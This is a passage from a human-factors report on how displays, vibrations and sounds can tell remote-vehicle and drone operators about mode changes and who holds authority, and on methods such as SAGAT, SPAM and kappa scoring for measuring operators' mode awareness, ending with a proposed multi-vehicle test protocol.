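Operators can miss text and color cues when they aren't looking at the display. In two simulator studies, Nadine Sarter and her colleagues tried cues that pilots could notice while looking elsewhere. Instructor pilots flew a simulated airliner and had to detect mode changes they had not commanded and other events, such as nearby traffic.

Aaron Sklar and Sarter tested vibration. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) gives the main figures for their 21 participants:

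| Cue | Mode changes noticed |
|---|---|
| Visual display only | 83% |
| Vibration on the wrist only | Nearly all |
| Both | Nearly all |

Pilots with the vibrating device responded to one event in about two seconds instead of five, and to most others about a second faster. Sarter, in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, adds that the advantage was greatest when pilots were busiest, and that neither flying accuracy nor the detection of other events suffered.

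Mark Nikolic and Sarter tested two cues for peripheral vision: a more conspicuous version of the usual annunciator and a strip of color along the bottom of both monitors. Pilots noticed more changes with either cue than with the usual annunciator, but still missed many. A later study found that such cues are harder to notice against a moving background of similar colors, which is a serious limitation for a drone operator whose screen is filled with live video.

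Both kinds of cue could also convey some information about what had changed. A vibration on the inner or outer wrist indicated which of two mode changes had occurred, and pilots misinterpreted 7 of 168 vibrations. When the cues were different colors in peripheral vision, they misidentified 1 of 576. Telling two changes apart is much easier than telling apart 12 vehicles with six modes each, so a vibration would be better as a prompt to look at the display, where the operator can read which vehicle has changed.

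Operators would probably notice fewer mode changes in ordinary work than the participants did, because spotting them was part of the participants' task. Even participants with only the visual display noticed 83 percent, more than the eye-tracking studies of airline crews would suggest. Pilots sometimes missed a vibration while using the arm with the device, for example to move the controls. Someone flying a drone by hand uses both arms, so designers would need to test the device during manual flight or put it elsewhere on the body.

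Spencer argues for using sound, which can also reach someone who is looking away. He recommends that an alert give pilots useful information about the problem, predict what is coming, arrive at the right time and seem to come from the relevant place in the cockpit. He bases this proposal on earlier research and does not test it. Existing alerts often sound only after a problem has begun. Spencer cites a NASA study of 500 incident reports in which the altitude alert prompted only 10 percent of recoveries by crews of highly automated aircraft, while air traffic controllers detected half of the altitude problems.

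Software can announce a mode change more easily than it can detect a mode error, because detecting an error requires information about what the operator intended. A spoken message such as "Drone 4 returning, low battery" identifies the vehicle, the new mode and the reason in a couple of seconds, while a shared tone, like the one in the Predator's ground station, doesn't convey any of these.

### Avoiding unnecessary takeovers

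Poor displays can also make operators take control when they don't need to. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver*, Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues (2021) had 20 people use a robot to check on the resident of a mock apartment. Clicking the map sent the robot off by itself, and clicking the video canceled that trip and returned the robot to manual driving. Twelve participants switched from autonomous navigation to manual driving. Their reasons included the robot getting stuck and uncertainty about what it was doing.

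An operator who takes over for that reason has used the controls to get information that the display should have provided. On this interface, clicking the picture also both moved the robot and changed the mode, so anyone who clicked just to nudge the robot would have canceled its destination too.

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* describes a display for people who remotely monitor automated road vehicles. It showed a timer for any stopped vehicle and a visual alert after 10 seconds. The alert reduced unnecessary interventions, presumably because the delay helped operators ignore vehicles that stopped briefly, such as to give way. A 10-second delay would be far too long for many aircraft.

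### Showing the state of a play

When one operator directs many vehicles through plays, the display needs a row for each play as well as for each vehicle. The US Air Force Research Laboratory led development of IMPACT, a prototype control station from which one operator directs air, ground and sea vehicles to defend a simulated military base. The operator chooses a type of play and a location, and the software selects the vehicles and plans their routes. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (2017) reports favorable evaluation results for the approach.

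This division of work makes authority harder to display. For example, an operator may call a play to inspect the north gate and leave the software to choose drone 7 for it. If drone 7 runs low on battery and the software sends drone 9 instead, the play can continue on schedule under the same name. The play's label would still be correct, but an operator who was about to use drone 7's camera would be surprised. A row for the play should therefore list its vehicles, mark any recent substitution, and show whether the operator or the software chose each one.

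### Proposals for augmented reality

Augmented-reality headsets can place information next to the robot instead of on a separate screen. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (Grubert, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) proposes using them to show who is currently allowed to command a robot, which robot or task that permission covers, what is waiting for approval and how to override the robot. The display would also distinguish a robot acting by itself from one waiting for approval, following a limit the user has set or moving cautiously because it is uncertain.

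In one of their scenarios, a robot supports a patient's leg while a nurse changes a dressing. Doctors, trainees and relatives may also be in the room, so the robot has to distinguish an order from a remark, and everyone benefits from seeing whose orders count. The headset could preview the leg's movement before the nurse approves it. In another scenario, a remote operator supervises several robot arms and sometimes takes direct control of one.

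Grubert and colleagues argue that showing who is in control in this way can reduce mode confusion, but they have not tested the idea in an experiment. They also concede that ordinary displays can show control modes. The headset has a clearer advantage when someone works beside the robot and needs to see where it will move. For a drone 2 kilometers away, the same status row on a screen might work as well. A headset could also crowd the operator's view, and Grubert and colleagues warn against turning the workspace into a dense planning display.

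### What standards require

Few current requirements cover notifying people when a robot changes mode. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and research papers into 21 categories, and only 10 of the requirements are about these notifications. In a second collection of 448 requirements, only 6 were, and none of those 6 came from aviation, health care or emergency response.

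These counts do not measure how strict the rules are, because one binding requirement can be worth more than a dozen suggestions. The wording is more informative:

| Information | Example requirement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Current mode | Notify the operator of mode changes in safety-critical operations | NASA |
| Who should act | Indicate whether the operator or the system is expected to perform an operation at a given time | FAA |
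| What comes next | Show the system's state and its projected future state, including failures | NASA |
| Taking control back | Let the operator override the automation and take partial or full manual control | MITRE, a US research organization |

The last requirement is for a means of taking over, not for a display that shows how to use it. The Mephisto's pilot had a working mode switch throughout, so a vehicle could meet this requirement and still leave its operator unsure how to regain control. The requirements are also weaker on showing why a mode changed. NASA requires decision aids to explain their recommendations, but a failsafe that turns a drone around does not make a recommendation. A team writing requirements for a new vehicle could close both gaps by requiring every notice of a mode change to include its cause and the control that reverses the change.

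US aviation regulations also require warning and caution alerts to reach crews through at least two senses. That fits Sarter's results, but applying the rule to every routine mode change would produce a great many alerts.

### When there are too many announcements

The main objection to better announcements is that they compete for attention with each other and with the operator's work, until people start to ignore them. If each vehicle changes mode once every ten minutes, a fleet of 12 produces 72 changes an hour. If only 6 of those need a response, a tone for every change would be irrelevant 11 times out of 12, and an operator could reasonably learn to ignore it. Conspicuous alerts can also make operators miss other changes, as the ground robot's flashing status bar may have done in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment.

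Designers can respond by ranking changes by urgency. Sarter describes alarms that indicate whether a failure is possible, probable or certain, and reports that under heavy workload they are better than on-off alarms at helping operators decide when to interrupt their work. A fleet display could update a row silently when a drone reaches a planned waypoint, highlight the row when a drone turns for home, and add a vibration or a spoken message when the operator has only seconds to act. Designers would reserve removing the video, as in the low-battery experiment, for still more urgent changes, if they used it at all.

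The ranking has to reflect a change's consequences, not how routine it is. The MD-88's switch to leveling off was routine, but it also disarmed the altitude capture, so a silent update would have been wrong. Any change that takes an option away from the operator, such as disabling the sticks, should rank highly.

The system can also ask for consent before a shift, so that the operator cannot miss it. In an experiment by McFarlane, reported by Sarter, people who could negotiate the timing of interruptions were most accurate on continuous tasks but risked dealing with the interruption too late. People responded promptly to immediate interruptions but made more errors in the task they had been doing. Consent therefore suits optional shifts, such as software offering to drive while the operator reads a sign. It suits a shift caused by a low battery only if the vehicle asks early and has a safe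 default. Drone 4 could ask at 27 percent battery, giving the operator 40 seconds to prepare or object, and turn for home at 25 percent if nobody answered.

Removing a mode eliminates the need to announce it. The T150's operator did this when it stopped using Stabilize. But some modes are useful enough to justify their announcements. A designer could first remove modes that crews rarely need, then rank the remaining changes, and ask for consent only for the few that can wait for an answer.

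## Measuring whether operators know the mode and who holds authority

Testers can find out whether a new display works by measuring what operators know while they use it. They need to ask about four things:

- which mode the vehicle is in
- who holds authority over each of its functions
- what the vehicle will do next
- what would change the mode or move authority to someone else

An operator can know one of these without the others. For example, they may know that a drone is returning home but not that its control sticks are disabled. A single score for all four would hide such gaps.

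In *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, Plum and Shi (2025) report that they know of no standard way to measure drivers' awareness of a car's modes. Most available methods come from research on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. That field has no agreed method for testing new systems either, according to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023).

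### Pausing the simulation to ask

The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks questions such as "Who is flying drone 7?" The experimenter compares the answers with the true state of the simulation.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which combines 14 earlier reviews, recommends first giving operators three to five practice runs. The first freeze should come at least 3 minutes into a run, and later ones should follow 3 to 6 minutes apart. Each freeze should last no more than 2 minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions.

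Questions about a whole fleet soon exceed these limits. Asking four questions about each of 12 vehicles means 48 questions per freeze, so testers have to choose a few vehicles each time. Ten freezes also require at least 30 minutes of mission time, plus up to 20 minutes for the questions.

SAGAT blanks the displays before asking its questions, so it tests what operators can recall. An operator who has forgotten a drone's mode, but would check it before touching the controls, is safer than the score suggests. The questions may also change what operators attend to, as Sarter and Woods argued in 1995. Someone who has just answered a question about a drone may start watching it. The 11 studies that looked for harm to performance or workload found none, but the questions could still have redirected attention. SAGAT also has to pause the task, which isn't possible with a real drone in flight.

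### Asking during the task

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the displays visible. The experimenter asks one question at a time, which the operator can put off until a convenient moment, and records the answer and the response time. Since the operator can read the answer off the screen, a correct answer may show only that the display is legible. A quick answer is better evidence that the operator already knew it, or at least knew where to look.

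The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) lets operators postpone questions, so it tends to sample calm moments, although operators may be most confused when they are busy. SPAM also worsened performance or increased workload in 6 of 15 studies.

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared how often each method detected an expected difference between two conditions. SAGAT did so in 94 percent of the 64 studies that used it as intended, and in 85.5 percent of all 152 studies. SPAM did so in 64 percent of studies. Endsley also devised SAGAT, and *Measuring Situation Awareness* notes that the evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's own reviews, although these cover studies by many other researchers.

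### Scoring 90 percent with no awareness

Suppose an operator says, at each of ten pauses, whether each of 12 vehicles is under autonomous or manual control, giving 120 answers in total. If the vehicles are autonomous in 108 of those cases, an operator who always answers "autonomous" scores 90 percent without looking at the display.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each answer occurs:

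kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The operator says "autonomous" every time and is right 90 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.

Another check is to score only the vehicles whose control has changed since the previous pause. Suppose there are 16 such cases, 8 in each direction. The table compares the operator who always says "autonomous" with two others. One always reports who controlled each vehicle at the previous pause. The other notices 12 of the 16 changes, missing 2 in each direction, and gets all the remaining answers right.

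| Operator | All answers | Kappa | Vehicles that had just changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "autonomous" | 108 of 120 (90%) | 0 | 8 of 16 |
| Is one pause behind | 104 of 120 (87%) | 0.26 | 0 of 16 |
| Notices most changes | 116 of 120 (97%) | 0.81 | 12 of 16 |

The operator whose answers are one pause out of date misses every change but still gets a positive kappa, because those answers remain correct for vehicles that did not change. Testers should therefore report both scores. They should also include changes in both directions, because if all 16 vehicles had switched to autonomous control, an operator who always answered "autonomous" would have scored 16 out of 16.

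All 120 answers come from one person, so they are not independent. To compare two displays, testers should calculate a score for each operator and then compare those scores.

### Timing responses and recording wrong actions

Testers can also change a vehicle's mode without warning and time the operator's response. This method doesn't require asking operators questions, but it yields no response time for those who never respond. If six of ten operators respond after an average of 5 seconds and four do nothing for a minute, reporting only the 5-second average leaves out the four most worrying results. An operator who responds late may also have noticed the change at once but seen no need to hurry.

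Commands that fit the wrong mode, such as pushing a drone's stick in a mode where it has no effect, are more specific evidence of mode confusion. But Plum and Shi point out that people can act wrongly while knowing the mode, or act correctly by luck while confused. A driver who texts when they should be supervising the car may think it needs no supervision, or may have decided that the message is worth the risk. Boos, Feldhütter and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Mode Errors and Intentional Violations in Visual Monitoring*.

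A log of stick inputs can be a poor measure of how many operators are confused about the mode. Suppose 100 operators each have a drone that is returning home and not responding to the stick. Ten believe they are flying it, and six of these push the stick. Of the other 90, nine push it to see whether it will respond. The log then shows 15 apparent mode errors, but only six come from confused operators. It also misses the four confused operators who did nothing. Asking operators afterwards why they pushed the stick could help separate the two groups, though some may not remember.

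### Eye tracking, physiological signals and self-ratings

Eye tracking runs continuously and can show whether an operator looked at a vehicle after it changed mode but, as the cockpit studies made clear, not whether the operator understood the change. Still, if an operator never looked and no sound or vibration announced the change, they probably missed it.

Heart rate is harder to interpret. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes three studies that compared it with SAGAT scores, and in two of them a higher heart rate went with better awareness. The low-battery experiment by Dehais and colleagues found the opposite.

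Brain recordings may be more promising. All three studies of electrical brain activity (EEG) in the same review found that it correlated with answers to questions about the situation. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, studied EEG and a light-based measure of brain activity as ways to measure awareness without freezing a simulation. But even a reliable signal of general awareness would not show which of 12 vehicles the operator was wrong about.

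Self-ratings are easy to collect, but they miss gaps in knowledge that operators don't know they have. In the telepresence-robot experiment by Olatunji and colleagues, participants rated how much they had learned about the apartment on a scale from 1 to 7. In the harder task, the average rating was above 5 at both levels of autonomy, yet fewer than half of the participants had spotted an object on the floor that could have caused a fall, although looking for such objects was part of the task. None of the three awareness questions covered the robot's mode or who was in control.

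Endsley argues that self-ratings of awareness mostly reflect confidence. In one study in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, people who rated their awareness higher were more confident in their answers but less accurate. Confidence is still worth recording with each answer, because an operator who is wrong about who controls a drone will probably check before acting if they are unsure, but has no reason to if they are certain.

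### Measuring mode awareness in cars

Some of the most direct research on mode awareness concerns cars that offer two similar kinds of automation. At Level 2 on the industry's scale, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over. A driver can therefore know that the car is steering but be wrong about whether they have to watch the road.

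*Mode Awareness and Automated Driving* (Kurpiers, Biebl and colleagues, 2020) proposes testing drivers' knowledge and behavior separately. Drivers answer questions about the systems' limits, controls and symbols, and about their own responsibilities, before and after a simulated drive. They first drive manually, then use Level 2, Level 3 and Level 2 again, for about 8 to 10 minutes each. Near the end, the car fails silently and continues straight where the road curves. Researchers record where drivers look and whether they intervene in time.

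Feldhütter and colleagues used a similar design in 2019. Their drivers looked at the center of the road for 89 percent of the manual drive, 51 percent of the first Level 2 drive and 18 percent of the second. When the car failed, 16 percent of drivers took over before the car began to leave the road, and 29 percent had not taken over by the time it was completely off the road.

Kurpiers and colleagues treat the falling attention as a typical sign of poor mode awareness. The fall from 89 to 51 percent happened before anyone had used Level 3, so Level 3 habits can't explain it. The later fall from 51 to 18 percent fits the idea that drivers carried those habits into Level 2, but they could also have become tired or come to trust a car that had worked perfectly so far. The researchers recognize these other explanations, so they add questions about knowledge and trust, but they had not yet validated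 the whole method.

In another simulator study, Forster, Geisel and colleagues (2020) let 49 drivers do a task on a screen whenever they felt safe. Drivers did more of it at Level 3 than at Level 2, as expected if they could tell the levels apart. They also did more at both levels as they gained experience, until their behavior settled in the third of five blocks. Testers who measure too early may therefore mistake unfamiliarity for caution. The average difference between levels does not show whether a particular driver knew the mode at a particular moment.

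*Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) reports a study of 16 drivers on a public highway in Sweden. A hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car whenever it was supposedly at Level 3. The researchers filmed the participants, asked them to think aloud and interviewed them afterwards.

| What the researchers observed | Times | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
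| Hands off the wheel at Level 2, where they had to stay on | 11 | 5 |
| Hands on the wheel at Level 3, where they could come off | 12 | 3 |
| Confusion about the mode after the car asked the driver to take over | 3 | 3 |

Kim and colleagues define mode confusion broadly and count all 26 observations as cases of it. The video alone cannot show how many drivers were wrong about which mode was active. In two of the 11 hands-off cases, drivers kept their hands hovering near the wheel, apparently to test the system. Drivers who held the wheel at Level 3 may have done so out of habit or caution, though one of them was still "trying to figure out the difference between the two different systems".

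The drivers' own words were most useful for the three cases after a takeover. Two of those drivers had understood the request to take over but expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had used before Level 3. It switched to manual instead. A test of only the current mode, given before the takeover, could have missed this error.

### What carries over to remote vehicles

The basic design should carry over well. Testers can give operators two modes that look alike but require different supervision, switch between them, and check what the operators know and what they do. They should also ask operators who is supposed to watch for obstacles, a duty that passed from the software to the support crew before the rowing-boat collision in Baltimore.

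Simulated tests may be more realistic for remote operators than for drivers, who know that they cannot be hurt in a simulator. Remote operators normally work from a screen and out of danger anyway.

The share of time spent looking at the road or vehicle is a useful measure for drivers but not for fleet operators. A driver who looks away from the road for most of a Level 2 drive is neglecting it, but an operator who divides their attention evenly among 12 vehicles can give each only about 8 percent of their time. It is more useful to measure how soon the operator looks at a vehicle after it changes mode.

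### Whether the measures agree and predict errors

The measures often disagree. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that Endsley found no significant correlation overall between SAGAT and the most common self-rating. It also describes another review, in which only four of ten studies found a significant correlation between eye movements and SAGAT or a variant of it. The measures can disagree without either being wrong, because an operator can look at a mode indicator without understanding it, or feel sure of the mode after it has changed.

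*A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* found 23 studies that evaluated mode awareness, but no tool that captured awareness, confusion and errors together. It recommends combining methods, such as pausing to ask participants questions and coding what they do. Plum and Shi were working on a newer review of definitions and measures in April 2026.

Better situation awareness tends to accompany better performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association. Endsley found SAGAT and SPAM about equally good at predicting performance. But in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), a response to an earlier online version of Endsley's paper, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues object that Endsley selected and scored results by statistical significance.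 Small studies reach significance mainly when they happen to find a large effect, so this procedure makes the link between awareness and performance look stronger than it is.

These findings concern situation awareness as a whole. Operators who know who holds authority will probably make fewer mode errors, but a moderate association between situation awareness and general performance does not show how many fewer. A multi-vehicle test could measure this directly by recording operators' answers about mode and authority, and their actions, for the same mode changes.

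### A protocol for a multi-vehicle test

The following plan is for a simulated fleet of 12 vehicles. Its numbers are a starting point for a pilot test, not an established standard.

1. **Log the truth.** For every vehicle, record the mode, who holds authority over each function, the cause of the last change and what would trigger the next one. Record separately when the display showed each change, so that a slow display does not count against the operator. Check the log by sending test commands, because software can report its own state wrongly, as in the MOSAIC quarry trial.
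2. **Train operators and test the rules.** Give several practice runs that include pauses. Then ask what each mode does and what ends it. An operator who fails this test may later make errors because they never learned a rule, not because they lost track.
3. **Insert rare shifts.** Four 30-minute runs with four unexpected shifts each give 16 per operator. If each vehicle also changes mode routinely once every ten minutes, the inserted shifts make up about one change in ten. Vary their direction and cause, and include vehicles the operator is not working with. The display should show them as it would in service, but nobody should warn the operator that they are coming.
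4. **Ask about a few vehicles.** Pause every 3 to 6 minutes at random and blank the displays. Ask the four questions about three vehicles, which makes 12 questions. Choose one vehicle that has just changed and two that have not, in random order, and let operators answer "don't know". Do not tell them the correct answers.
5. **Leave half of the inserted shifts alone.** After these, ask nothing until the operator has had time to respond, because a question about a vehicle draws attention to it. Record the first look, the first suitable command and any command that fits the old mode. Count operators who never respond.
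6. **Replay the unclear cases.** After each run, show operators the recording and ask what they thought was happening and why they acted as they did.

Testers should score the four questions separately, and vehicles that have just changed separately from the rest. For the shifts followed by a pause, they can also compare where operators looked with what they answered:

| Looked at the vehicle after the shift | Answered correctly | Likely explanation |
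|---|---|---|
| No | No | Missed the change |
| Yes | No | Misread or misunderstood the display |
| No | Yes | Heard an alert, predicted the change or guessed |
| Yes | Yes | Knew about the change, so a later wrong command may be a slip or a deliberate choice |

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. A vibration might help operators who never looked, but not those who looked and misunderstood.

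The last run can end with a silent failure like the one in the car studies. For example, the display could still show "Mission" after the drone has stopped following its route. Testers should do this only once per operator, because operators will watch for it afterwards. With real vehicles, testers would have to replace the pauses with short questions at quiet moments and insert only shifts that remain safe if the operator misses them.
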